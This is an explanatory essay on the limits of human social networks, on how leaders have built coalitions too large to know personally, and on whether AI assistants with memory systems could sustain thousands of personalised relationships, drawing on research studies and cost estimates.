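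The reversed pattern is a more useful prediction because few people had noticed it before. Tamarit and colleagues looked for it in five communities. They expected the usual pattern among students at a Middle Eastern university and the reversed one among four groups of immigrants in Spain, who might have few chances to make friends outside their own community.

| Community | Networks analysed | Share with the reversed pattern |
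|---|---|---|
| University students | 83 | 2% |
| Bulgarians in Roses | 25 | 96% |
| Sikhs in Barcelona | 24 | 88% |
| Chinese in Barcelona | 21 | 86% |
| Filipinos in Barcelona | 25 | 68% |

The paper gives an overall figure of 75% for the immigrants, but its figures for the four groups work out at about 84%. Either way, the contrast with the students is very large.

The Bulgarian result fits the model best because that community had only about 80 members. The Barcelona communities each had thousands, so the model applies to them only if their members had few realistic chances to make friends, an assumption the researchers partly inferred from the results.

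The students and the immigrants also answered different questions. Each student rated every other student in the study, while each immigrant named 30 people and rated those, and people asked for names tend to start with those they are close to. The researchers reply that leaving out the outer part of an ordinary network would not reverse the pattern in the rest of it. They also cite a 1973 study that, much like the student study, asked people on an ocean research ship about everyone else on the expedition. It suggests averages of 14.6 people in the innermost layer and 26.7 in the first two combined, so the second layer added only about 12. This is better support than the Barcelona data, because a ship really does limit whom people can befriend.

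In their 2022 paper, Tamarit and colleagues dropped the layers and let the effort a tie requires take any value, so that the circles weren't built into the method. They applied this version to the phone records of Saramäki's 24 school leavers. Participants with more contacts had a larger share of low-effort ties, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.84 in the three periods. A fixed limit on total effort would have this effect, since someone who adds contacts has less effort available for each.

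### Is the budget hours or mental effort?

The model works equally well whether the limit is time or mental capacity, and an evening with a friend uses both. The main evidence for a separate mental limit comes from brain scans. In a 2012 study summarised by Saramäki and colleagues, Powell and colleagues found that people with a larger orbital prefrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, tended to have larger social networks. Differences in mentalising skill statistically explained the link, which fits Dunbar's account of mentalising.

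Dunbar describes the correlations between brain regions and network size, in humans and in monkeys, as significant, which means they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be weak. The correlations also mostly concern the inner layers. Tamarit and colleagues note that people in this kind of study list only about 10 to 30 contacts, so the scans are little help in explaining what stops a network at 150.

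The scans also don't show that a larger region causes a larger network. An active social life might enlarge the region instead, and Saramäki and colleagues cite research in which the size of a macaque's social network affected its brain circuits. Something else, such as an outgoing personality, might influence both. The statistical link through mentalising doesn't settle this, because the same correlations could arise if people with more friends get more practice at mentalising. Dunbar also cites a study of adolescents in which those with too many or too few friends had smaller brain regions of this kind. If the size of these regions simply set the number of friends, the adolescents with the most friends should have had the largest regions.

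Some people may also prefer a few intense relationships to many looser ones, in which case their networks reflect preference as much as any limit. Li and colleagues found only modest support for this. Extraversion did not predict how people thought they divided their energy. People with higher self-esteem reported giving slightly less to their five closest relationships and slightly more to the next ten. The traits and background details in the analysis together explained only about 11% of the variation in the share for the closest five.

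Some evidence suggests that time is not the only limit. Hall's participants gained little closeness from time at work or in class, so what people do with the time also matters. Miritello and colleagues found that communication capacity declines gradually between the ages of 16 and 70. If free time alone set the limit, capacity should recover around retirement, although the decline may instead reflect older people using the recorded channels less.

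Social networking sites and instant messaging offer another test, because they save time without making other people easier to understand. Saramäki and colleagues cite a study in which using them did not lead to larger offline networks or closer offline relationships. This result is consistent with a limit on mental effort, but also with a limit on time if friendships depend on time spent face to face, which messages do not replace. Saramäki and colleagues think separating the two explanations will take different kinds of data, because the time people spend on a relationship may determine how close it becomes.

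## How do people already build coalitions larger than they can know?

Whether time or mental effort sets the limit, it restricts only the size of the group one person can hold together through personal ties. People still form states, parties and firms with thousands or millions of members. Leaders of these larger groups rely on deputies, records of people they can't remember, a position between otherwise unconnected groups, or reasons to cooperate that don't depend on people knowing each other. All of these lack something that a personal tie provides.

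### Deputies and offices

Formal offices seem to appear at about the size where personal ties stop being enough. In his 1993 paper, Dunbar cites the anthropologist Forge, who studied farming communities in New Guinea and concluded that kinship and marriage could hold a community together up to about 150 people, but that larger ones stayed stable only if they had formal roles. Dunbar also cites Naroll, another anthropologist, who compared 30 societies, from hunter-gatherers to large-scale farmers. Naroll found that the bigger a society's largest settlement, the more specialised occupations and organisational structures it had, and he estimated that a settlement needed officials with real authority once it reached about 500 people.

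Dunbar reconciles the two figures by noting that Naroll used the largest settlement in each society. He says the average would be lower, probably not far from 150, but gives no calculation. The findings also don't show that officials appear because people lose track of one another. A larger settlement has more quarrels to settle and more work to coordinate, so it might need officials even if everyone knew everyone else.

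Deputies extend a leader's reach because each deals with only a few people. An army company usually has three or four platoons, so its commander can work mainly through their leaders. A manager can supervise far fewer people when their jobs overlap, because the manager also has to follow the relations among them. Five subordinates make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. In the 1930s, management writers used similar arithmetic to argue that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose jobs depend on one another. This was advice more than measurement, and a supervisor whose staff do separate, routine jobs can manage many more.

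Suppose each manager in an organisation directs ten people. The fifth level below the leader then has 100,000 people, although the leader deals personally with only ten. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above it meant, the fifth level carries out about 59% (0.9^5) of what the leader meant. Smaller teams make this worse because they add levels. Reaching 100,000 people takes eight levels with five people per manager, which leaves 43%, and four levels with twenty, which leaves 66%.

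The 90% figure is invented, and real losses vary from level to level. Leaders can recover some of the loss by inspecting work and demanding reports, but this takes more staff. Dunbar cites a 1955 study by Terrien and Mills, who found that larger organisations need more control officials to run smoothly.

Besides distortion, the leader risks losing many people at once. In the same example, each of the ten top deputies heads a group of 11,111 people, counting the deputy, which is a tenth of the organisation. The leader may know only the deputy, and if the deputy leaves, the rest may follow.

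### A deputy with his own following

James Farley, who managed Franklin Roosevelt's 1932 presidential campaign and later chaired the Democratic National Committee, was a deputy of this kind. In American Heritage's interview *“Big Jim” Farley*, he said that in 1931 he sent about 7,000 Democratic politicians and organisers a table showing how well Roosevelt had done in New York, with his own card attached, and received many letters in reply. In an oral history, Farley (1968) also recalled crossing the country that June, ostensibly to attend a convention of the Elks, a social club. Much of Roosevelt's contact with the party therefore went through Farley.

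The people Farley relied on had their own aims. In 1936, when he was about to predict that Vermont would vote Republican, the state's Democratic leader asked him not to because it would hurt the party's candidate for governor. Farley published the prediction anyway.

Farley then became a problem for Roosevelt in the same way. He refused to join Roosevelt's attempt to unseat Democratic opponents of the New Deal in the 1938 primaries. In 1940 he opposed a third term, let supporters put his own name forward for the nomination, and won 72 votes at the convention.

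The break hurt Roosevelt less than it might have. Just before the election, Farley telegraphed about 11,000 members of Democratic county committees in New York, urging them to get Roosevelt's voters to the polls. He did so out of loyalty to the party and because he didn't want to be blamed if the state went Republican. He told the interviewer that whatever strength he had came from his association with Roosevelt. If he was right, a deputy can't simply take a leader's coalition with him, though Farley's unusual loyalty to the party makes his case a weak test of that danger.

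### Files, card indexes and prompters

A record of personal details about a politician's contacts is still called a Farley file. According to Political Dictionary's *Farley file*, Farley kept notes on everyone Roosevelt met, such as the names of their spouse and children, so that Roosevelt could appear to remember them. The original file is hard to find. The Library of Congress guide *The Papers of James A. Farley* (2021) describes about 106,000 items, including letters, scrapbooks and diary memoranda he dictated, but lists no index of contacts. The file could have stayed with Roosevelt's staff or the party. The claim that Farley could call 50,000 Democrats by their first names is also weakly supported, since American Heritage reports it only as his reputation.

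David Rockefeller, who ran Chase Manhattan Bank, left a much better record. Cooper Hewitt's *The Power of the Rolodex* (2014) quotes his description of an electronic card file with more than 100,000 entries. Each card listed his first contact with a person and every later meeting, so he could review this history before they met again. After his death, a reporter inspected the file for The Wall Street Journal's *David Rockefeller’s Rolodex Was the Stuff of Legend. Here’s a First Peek*. The file held about 200,000 cards on about 100,000 people, in a five-foot-high machine he had kept for around half a century.

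If Rockefeller added these 100,000 people at a steady rate over 50 years, he met about 2,000 new ones a year, or more than five a day. The average person spends 250 hours a year socialising, which would give each of them just nine seconds a year. Rockefeller probably spent far more time with people, but even ten times as much would give each only a minute and a half. The cards solved the problem of remembering people, but they didn't give him more time to spend with them. He also couldn't learn from the cards whether someone he had met twice would take a risk for him.

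Roman politicians relied on slaves called nomenclators to remember people for them. A nomenclator memorised the names of influential people and of his master's clients, the poorer citizens who gave a patron political support in return for help. According to *Nomenclatores* (Castán Pérez-Gómez, 2023), election candidates had 24 days to campaign, mostly by walking around the Forum and greeting voters. The nomenclator walked beside the candidate and whispered each voter's name and whatever else he knew, so that the candidate could ask about the voter's family. Castán Pérez-Gómez thinks most senators probably had at least one nomenclator, although there were few of them compared with other kinds of slaves.

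Everyone knew about the trick, but voters seem to have enjoyed the attention anyway. A campaign handbook attributed to Cicero's brother Quintus told candidates that country people considered a politician a friend if he just knew their names. History Today calls this advice odd because Romans did not normally count casual acquaintances as friends.

Some Romans thought the practice dishonest. In *Pro L. Murena*, a speech defending a politician accused of electoral bribery, Cicero mocked the prosecutor Cato for using a nomenclator. He said it was shameful that Cato's servant knew citizens better than Cato did, and asked why Cato greeted them less carefully once he had won. Cicero had a nomenclator too, so his outrage was partly for show, but the complaint was fair, because it was the slave who knew the citizens and the candidate's friendliness could end with the election.

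An aide who controls information can also control access. At the morning receptions where clients greeted their patron, the nomenclator helped decide who came in and in what order. Some took bribes for this, and a patron who couldn't recognise his own clients would have had trouble noticing.

### The Medici as the only link

In early fifteenth-century Florence, the Medici family controlled a large party through a fairly small number of ties. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, mapped the marriages, business dealings, loans and friendships among 92 of the city's leading families. They treated everyone with the same surname as one family, which typically had about nine households. They counted 42 families on the Medici side, which would be about 380 households.

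The rival party, the oligarchs, had 41 families. Their median wealth was 21,053 florins, almost the same as the 20,874 for families in the Medici party. The parties differed in how their families were connected. Medici supporters had ties to the Medici but few to one another, like the spokes of a wheel, whereas the oligarchs had married into one another's families many times.

Padgett and Ansell measured this with a centralisation score, which is 0 when all families act as go-betweens equally and 1 when every connection passes through a single family.

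| Type of tie | Medici party | Oligarchs |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.362 | 0.184 |
| Business and personal loans | 0.429 | 0.198 |

The Medici's supporters formed two groups that despised each other and rarely met. The Medici married into old, high-ranking families from other parts of Florence, and did business with newer families, mostly from their own district.

This arrangement gave the Medici control over their supporters. A supporting family usually had to go through the Medici to get anything from the rest of the elite, and it would lose that access if it left the party. Supporters who disliked how the Medici were running things had few ties to one another through which to organise against them. In a crisis, supporters received one set of instructions, while each oligarch family consulted several relatives of equal rank and got conflicting advice.

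The difference showed in September 1434, when Rinaldo degli Albizzi, who led the oligarchs, told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. Only some came. While he tried to gather more, others looked around, changed their minds and left. Medici supporters quickly gathered to defend the government palace, even though Cosimo de' Medici and his brother were in exile in Venice and could send instructions only in secret. The oligarchs gave up without a battle, and Cosimo returned and took over the state.

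Cosimo seldom spoke in public or explained what he wanted. He would end a meeting with a petitioner by saying something like "Yes my son, I shall look into that." Padgett and Ansell argue that this vagueness let people with opposing interests each interpret him in their own way. It probably helped that his supporters had little chance to compare their interpretations.

The case explains persuasively why the party held together, but it is less helpful on how anyone could copy it. Cosimo did not plan the network, and according to Padgett and Ansell he realised what it could do only late, during a war with Milan. Florentine snobbery kept the two halves apart without any effort on his part.

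The evidence on recruitment also has a problem. Among the newer families, 90% of those with business ties to the Medici and 96% of those with loan or patronage ties became active supporters. But the historian Dale Kent compiled the list of supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici. Families with Medici ties were more likely to leave such letters, which would inflate both percentages.

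Florentine merchants used a similar structure in business. Padgett describes the "business systems" that appeared in the late 1300s as sets of legally separate companies linked through one person or a few controlling partners.

### Shared identity, law and pay

Most members of a state or a large party never deal with its leader. They cooperate partly because they see one another as members of the same group. Dunbar noticed in accounts of small-scale societies that beyond the clan or village, people tend to know others by category, as "us" or "them", rather than by name. A category can include any number of people without anyone having to remember each of them.

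Roman candidates also relied on this kind of appeal. Historians long treated the campaign handbook as proof that private ties decided Roman politics. Morstein-Marx (2022) objects in *Publicity, Popularity and Patronage in the Commentariolum Petitionis* that this reading dismisses candidates' appeals to the anonymous public as a façade. If he is right, even a candidate with an excellent nomenclator needed votes from people neither of them knew.

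Shared identity makes people loyal to the group rather than to the leader, which is a weakness from the leader's point of view. Farley's loyalty to the Democratic Party helped Roosevelt in 1940, but it would have helped another Democratic nominee just as much. A leader who knows people only as members of a category also can't tell which of them are wavering, or why.

Law lets strangers cooperate because they obey an office regardless of who holds it. But Padgett and Ansell explain that people accept rules as legitimate only while they believe that whoever judges by them is not acting out of self-interest, so a ruler who openly uses the rules for personal ends undermines them. Law can therefore get millions of people to obey, but mostly for purposes they regard as lawful.

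A leader can pay people who believe in neither him nor the rules, but the cost rises with every person added, and a rival can offer more. Some Romans visited several great houses each morning, hoping for money or a gift. A Roman campaign handbook advised candidates to flatter these visitors so that those who only pretended to support them might become real supporters. Cicero told the jury at Murena's trial that the Senate objected to a crowd following a candidate only if he had hired it.

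### Dealing with everyone directly

A leader who could maintain a real relationship with all 100,000 people in the earlier example would need no chain of deputies. If the same 10% of the leader's meaning were lost between the leader and each follower, 90% would get through instead of 59%. No deputy could leave and take 11,110 others along, and the leader would hear about doubts and grievances directly from the people who had them.

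Such a leader could also be the main or only link among followers, as the Medici were, even in a society that didn't keep those followers apart. This would make it harder for them to organise against the leader, at least until they found one another by other means. It would also make the coalition fragile, because followers with no ties to one another would have nothing to hold them together if the leader disappeared. The Medici party survived the exile partly because the brothers could still get messages through.

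People also needed a reason to act, which direct contact alone would not give them. The Medici offered marriages, loans and business to families that wanted them, and the newer families could expect little from the oligarchs, who mostly snubbed them.

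## Could an AI keep thousands of personalised relationships going at once?

AI assistants already deal directly with far more people than any leader could. *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement from OpenAI, describes building a memory for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Few of these users have a relationship with ChatGPT in Dunbar's sense, which requires a shared history, trust and some obligation to help. Engineers have worked hardest on the shared history, because a language model alone keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

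### What happens to one remark

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in May that they have a work trip to Singapore in July, an example OpenAI itself uses. For the rest of that conversation, the model can use the remark without any special memory because it is in the context window, the text the model can take in at once when it writes a reply. When the conversation ends, the remark is lost unless other software has stored it.

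The simplest store is a list of notes, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. ChatGPT wrote these notes during the conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as the word "remember", so it probably wouldn't have noted a passing mention of Singapore. Notes also went out of date, so in September the list might still have included a note that the user was leaving for Singapore in July.

Since 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has gone through users' past chats and summarised what matters in them, including things nobody asked it to keep. The 2026 version also updates the summary as time passes. For example, after a user's trip to Singapore, it changes the entry to record that they went there in July 2026. When the user asks in the autumn for takeaway food that is still open, the model gets this summary along with the question and looks for places near their home. With an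 outdated summary, in OpenAI's example, it recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore.

A summary leaves things out, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. Retrieval can fill some of the gaps by searching old conversations for passages related to the new question and copying the best matches into the context window. Anthropic's assistant Claude does this when someone asks what they discussed before, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude could find the name of a Singapore hotel in the original chat even if no note mentioned it. It also saves notes by topic during a conversation, so the next chat can use a change of plan immediately.

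So months later, the model reads about the remark, much as David Rockefeller read his cards before a meeting. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the notes made from it. They can omit what a friend would be most likely to remember, because by default Claude does not save notes on sensitive subjects such as a user's health, religion or politics.

### Remembering a fact and using it

These systems are improving quickly. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. But if 10,000 people each relied on an AI to recall one fact a day, a success rate of 82.8% would still produce 1,720 lapses a day. The actual number could be lower, since test questions may be harder than everyday ones.

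Early tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly checked whether a system could find a fact in a long history. LoCoMo's conversations averaged about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and LongMemEval's about 115,000, compared with 2.7 million in *GroupMemBench* (2026). Even plain recall is still a problem. In *DiaLong*, Bianchi, Aslan and Saito (2026) had models judge 40 statements about a very long conversation as true or false, and concluded that the latest models still need better memory.

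Using a fact at the right moment is harder than recalling it. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,395 test questions based on 50 real group chats that included an AI assistant. In one chat, people planning a trip agreed to leave on 1 May and later changed the date to 30 April. Some questions ask for a fact from the chat. Others ask for help, such as a reminder about booking tickets, and a reply that uses the old date loses marks.

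The memory system with the best recall found 62.1% of the facts it needed, compared with 57.0% for the same model reading the whole chat history. But on requests for help, it scored 0.247 out of 1, while the model with the full history scored 0.431. Hu and colleagues then looked at facts that memory systems recalled when asked directly but didn't use when responding to a related request. In 36% of these cases, the fact never reached the context window, generally because the request didn't name it and the search missed it. In the other 64%, the fact was in the context window, but the model didn't apply it.

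Outdated facts cause particular trouble when nobody says outright that they have changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then suggests a cycling route is relying on an outdated fact. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of such questions right overall. Asked directly whether a fact still held, it spotted 92% of simple changes, such as a move to another city. When a question was based on the old fact, the model objected only 30% of the time. For changes with indirect consequences, like the broken leg, these figures fell to 69% and 14%.

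The models in that test date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Improving the software around the model also helps a lot. A prototype by Chao and colleagues checks old notes against each new piece of information and marks the ones that no longer hold. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

An AI can also attach a fact to the wrong person or pass it on to someone who shouldn't have it. *SocialMemBench* (2026) describes memory systems that file a statement under the person who made it instead of the person it concerns, and one that merges people who share a name. Many people in a list of 10,000 contacts would share a name. *GateMem* (2026) tests memory systems that several people share, including whether a system withholds facts from people not entitled to them and forgets what it should delete. It found that current designs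 "remain brittle" in this setting even though they do well on ordinary recall.

### Ten thousand people at ten minutes a day

Ten thousand people who each talk with an AI for ten minutes a day produce 100,000 minutes of conversation a day, or about 1,667 hours. If the conversations were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 70 instances could handle them. A person who talked for all 16 of their waking hours could hold 96 such conversations a day, so it would take about 104 people to hold all 10,000.

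Real demand would be uneven. If a fifth of the day's conversation fell in one evening hour, the service would need 333 instances for that hour. If all 10,000 people wanted to talk in the same ten minutes, as members of a coalition might in a crisis, it would need 10,000. An instance here is one conversation in progress. A single computer can handle several, because the model is idle while the user reads and types.

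Hu and colleagues compared the cost of an assistant that retrieved relevant passages with that of one that reread the whole chat history for every reply, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. The 2,395 replies cost $55.0 with retrieval, including setting up the search, and $260.4 with the full history. The table uses these costs to give a rough estimate for 10,000 people, assuming one written reply a minute, or 100,000 replies a day.

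| | Retrieval | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Text read for each reply | 9,539 tokens | 52,435 tokens |
| Cost of each reply | 2.3 cents | 10.9 cents |
| Cost per day for 10,000 people | about $2,300 | about $10,900 |
| Cost per person per year | about $84 | about $397 |
| Score on requests for help | 0.362 | 0.431 |

Spoken conversation would probably cost more, while discounts for text the model has just processed could reduce the cost. Paying people an assumed $20 an hour for the same 1,667 hours would cost about $33,000 a day.

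The full-history figure would hold only for the first few weeks. If each exchange added about 270 tokens, a user's history would pass 52,435 tokens in about 20 days and reach almost a million within a year. Rereading all of it for every reply would then cost roughly $200,000 a day for the 10,000 people. Long relationships therefore have to rely on retrieval and summaries, even though many of the memory errors arise there. Retrieval loses only some of the quality and costs about a fifth as much. More elaborate memory is not always cheaper than rereading, since the system with the best recall cost $814.9 in the same test.

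OpenAI says it also had to cut the computing power required for its new memory feature by a factor of about five before it could offer free users an acceptable version.

For a service with only 10,000 users, though, money is a modest obstacle. Another thousand people would add a tenth to the bill but, unlike in a human network, take no time away from the first 10,000. On these figures, an AI wouldn't have to accept weaker ties as its network grows, though people may have to.

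### Are many instances one party?

If a company hired people for these conversations, it would need about 208 of them on eight-hour shifts, and each user would get to know an employee rather than the head of the company. Unlike these employees, instances of an AI all run the same model, usually under the same instructions. Any of them can also read the record of an earlier conversation and continue it.

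An experiment on AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own, suggests how much the record contributes. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents different personas and let each write its own memory. They then gave some agents another agent's memory. The recipient's behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping personas had a slightly smaller effect. An instance that takes over both the persona and the record should therefore seem much like the one before it, so a user would probably feel that they are dealing with one party.

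The same result suggests that instances with different records could gradually come to behave differently. An AI with 10,000 users would have 10,000 histories, and each might affect its behaviour in a different way. The effect could be weaker for an assistant, though, because its notes are mostly about the user, while the agents' memories recorded their own experiences.

For a coalition, it matters more whether a promise from one instance binds the others. Suppose one instance of an AI tells a member of a political club that it will back her for treasurer, and ten minutes later another instance tells her rival the same thing. Most current assistants keep a separate memory for each user, which protects privacy but would prevent them from detecting the conflict. Even when an organisation pays for Claude, the account's owners cannot read a member's memories.

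One remedy is a shared record of commitments that every instance checks before it promises anything. Passing the news from instance to instance works badly in large groups. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, simulated a group in which a member who had been cheated told four others, chosen at random. When the group became a hundred times larger, the share of decisions in which members had heard the relevant gossip fell from 0.75 to 0.013. With a public record, the share who had the relevant information stayed near 0.93. The group size at which gossip failed was proportional to the number of members told multiplied by how long they kept the report. The simulated members followed fixed rules, so they always used the information they had, whereas a language model might read the list of commitments and still overlook one.

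A list works best for definite promises, such as a promised date or vote. It helps less with remarks like Cosimo de' Medici's habitual "I shall look into that", which several people could take as support. But unlike Cosimo's followers, an AI's users have written transcripts that they can send to each other.

A shared record also makes it easier for private details to reach the wrong person. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents pool lessons from their work with different users but keep each user's preferences separate. Similarly, a shared list of commitments could record each promise but leave out the private details that led to it. Even this might reveal something, because if an instance suddenly refuses to back one candidate, people could guess that it has promised to back another.

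People already deal with a bank as one party. It has to honour an agreement that a clerk signed, even if the customer has never met its directors. With suitable records, many instances of an AI could form one party in the same sense. However, the company that runs them could give every instance new instructions overnight, or end all the relationships at once by withdrawing the model.

### Knowing how contacts relate to each other

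In Dunbar's account, much of the mental work is keeping track of how one's contacts relate to each other. An AI could easily store these relations, but the 100,000 friendships in the earlier example of 10,000 people would take 2 million tokens at 20 tokens each. That is about 38 times as much text as the model read per reply in the full-history test above. The AI would therefore have to pick out the few relations relevant to each conversation, and retrieval works worst when a request doesn't mention the information it depends on.

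Tests show that this is harder with several people. With the full history and the same model, the score on requests for help was 0.505 when the reply depended on one fact, 0.435 when it depended on several, often from different people, and 0.303 when some of those facts conflicted. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes two causes that would matter in a coalition. Some systems confuse who said something with whom it concerns, and group summaries can make a few members' opinion look like a consensus. A leader who mistook that opinion for a consensus would overlook the members who were about to leave.

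If both people in a friendship or a quarrel talked to the same AI regularly, it could hear both accounts and notice a falling-out within days, an advantage over most human go-betweens. Existing products mostly collect one side. Claude's memory can include the people in a user's life, but the information about them comes from that user. In a University of California article, Kato describes a project to build an alternative to companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. Its "social memory graph" would connect the people and events in a user's stories, such as which cousin took part in which episode. That would help someone keep track of their own family, but the graph would still contain only their version of events.

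### Software that keeps up a person's ties

An AI might also enlarge a person's network by handling some of their relationships for them. In *Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar*, Raptis, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) model an avatar that meets its owner's friends in a virtual world while the owner is busy. In the model, each friend needs a certain amount of time each year, some meetings have deadlines, and some friends cannot share a time slot, perhaps because they dislike each other. In simulations, the avatar reduced the penalties for late meetings and freed time that its owner could spend on new relationships.

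In the model, the avatar also has to brief its owner after each meeting, because a friend the owner doesn't think about would fade into an acquaintance. The model also caps the time spent on briefings, since the owner's attention is limited. The gain therefore depends on how much shorter a briefing is than the meeting it replaces.

By the earlier estimate, a person has about 100 hours a year for the outer 135 people in their network. If an avatar went to the meetings instead and briefed its owner in a tenth of the time, the same 100 hours would cover 1,350 people. The one-tenth figure is invented, but as long as briefings take some time, the number of people the owner can keep up with is limited. The owner would also have to remember and care about what was in 1,350 sets of briefings.

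Raptis and colleagues assume that friends still find meetings with an avatar meaningful. This is the model's weakest assumption, because friends may not accept an avatar's attention as a substitute for its owner's. Cicero made a similar complaint about Cato's nomenclator, and an avatar would hold the conversation as well as remember the names.

Real products are more limited. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot can text its owner unprompted, and it has the same memory in texts as in the app. It cannot text anyone else. Still, software that starts conversations removes one obstacle to maintaining a large network, because an AI could contact each person weekly or monthly without forgetting anyone.

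### Do AI agents have a limit of their own?

Several studies have let AI agents choose their own contacts, and most of the agents ended up with few. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) examines 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a messaging network that Calin created. Two agents could exchange messages only after both had agreed to a trust link. The agents had 6.29 links each on average, close to the size of the innermost layer of a person's social network.

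But 401 of the agents had a link to themselves, and without these self-links the average is 5.01. The best-connected agent had 39 links, and 66 agents had no links to other agents. Calin took the data from a single day in February 2026 and acknowledges that the numbers may be low only because the network was young. Agents also tended to link with others that had registered at about the same time, which suggests that their links depended on which agents were available. In any case, the number of links is a poor measure of capacity, because a trust link takes almost no effort to keep.

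Alisch and colleagues measured actual conversation in a world of 50 agents, which they ran ten times from the same starting point, with no goals or assigned partners. Almost all the agents were in contact in the first hours, but after 65 hours the connected core of the network consisted of a few pairs. Once two agents stopped talking, they almost never started again, but pairs that had been in contact for seven hours in a row usually stayed in contact.

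People also concentrate on a few friends, but the agents may have done so for a different reason. They gained nothing from having more partners, and each world had only 50 agents, so none could have more than 49 partners. The result also changed with the set-up, which suggests that it does not reflect a fixed limit on AI relationships. Agents running on two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, had more contacts and kept more lasting partners, as did agents with a different set of personas.

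*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) tracked 32,000 agents for about a year on Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents. An unusually large number of them had between 10 and 25 follow links. The data end in May 2024, so the models are old. Following another account also takes an agent as little effort as creating a trust link.

A better way to test for a limit would be to give an agent more and more to track and check when its performance drops. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*. Their agents organised between 2 and 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees, and had to avoid proposing times that someone had already refused. Some agents had a very small memory of at most 1,500 tokens, while others could read every reply.

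With two meetings, the different kinds of memory performed about equally well. With 20, agents that dropped their oldest messages proposed a time that had already been refused in 97% of cases. Letting the model choose which conversations to keep in the same small memory reduced this to 58%. Access to the full history reduced it to about 11%, almost as good as giving the agent just the conversation it needed, but took 10.5 times as many tokens to read.

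So the agents did have a limit, set by the size of the memory the researchers gave them. Tokens play the same role here as the fixed amount of time or mental effort in the model by Tamarit and colleagues, except that an AI's developer can buy more tokens or start another instance. Scheduling is much simpler than friendship, so an AI might still reach some other limit when it has to work out what thousands of people want from one another. None of these experiments tested whether it would.

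### Which human limits remain

Unlike a person's time, an AI's computing budget can grow with the number of relationships. If the budget doubles whenever the number of relationships doubles, the average for each stays the same, and the ten-thousandth can get as much attention as the first. This removes the limit on time on the AI's side, as long as someone pays for the computing.

Memory for names and past events also stops being a limit, since storage is cheap. But current systems still struggle to understand people. They often fail to apply what they have stored, and they do worse when a reply depends on several people whose wishes conflict. More computing power and better software ease this problem, and the jump from 8.7% to 68.0% in the test of outdated facts shows that it can shrink quickly. Still, an AI's advantage over people is least certain in mentalising, which Dunbar considers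 central to human networks.

The other person has no more time than before. Ten minutes a day comes to about 61 hours a year, almost a quarter of the 250 hours the average person spends socialising.

The AI's attention is also weaker evidence of commitment than an hour of a friend's time. Ten minutes with an AI takes nothing from its other users and might cost the company that runs it 23 cents, so a user can learn very little from those ten minutes about whether the AI or the company would make a real sacrifice for them.

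## How much room do people have for a relationship with an AI?

An AI with 10,000 users needs only one place in each user's life, so people's own limits do not stop it from having thousands of relationships. They limit how much time each person can give it, and how many rival AIs each person has time for. Ten minutes a day is a lot, about three times what each of a person's five closest contacts usually gets.

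### How many people use AI for company

Surveys give very different answers because they ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The Next Web (2026) reported that about half of US adults did not use chatbots at all. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 27% for May, but this includes people who use AI for amusement or for advice on personal matters.

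Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Young people seem keener. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 of them, 33% said they had an AI companion (*New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Slashdot, 2026). Most of that 33% must also have had a close human friend, since 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person.

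Someone can use AI for comfort without being attached to it. A third of the 27% in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, or about 9% of US adults, considered their AI a friend.

Personal use looks rarer when it is measured as a share of messages, since someone who confides in ChatGPT once a week may also send it hundreds of questions about other things. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of OpenAI's data on 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Among the 625 ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues studied, such topics made up 3.2% of conversations, yet only a fifth of the users said they had never used AI for social purposes.

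Attachment is far more common on Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that 51% of the users surveyed described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner, though only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service.

### What happens over weeks and months

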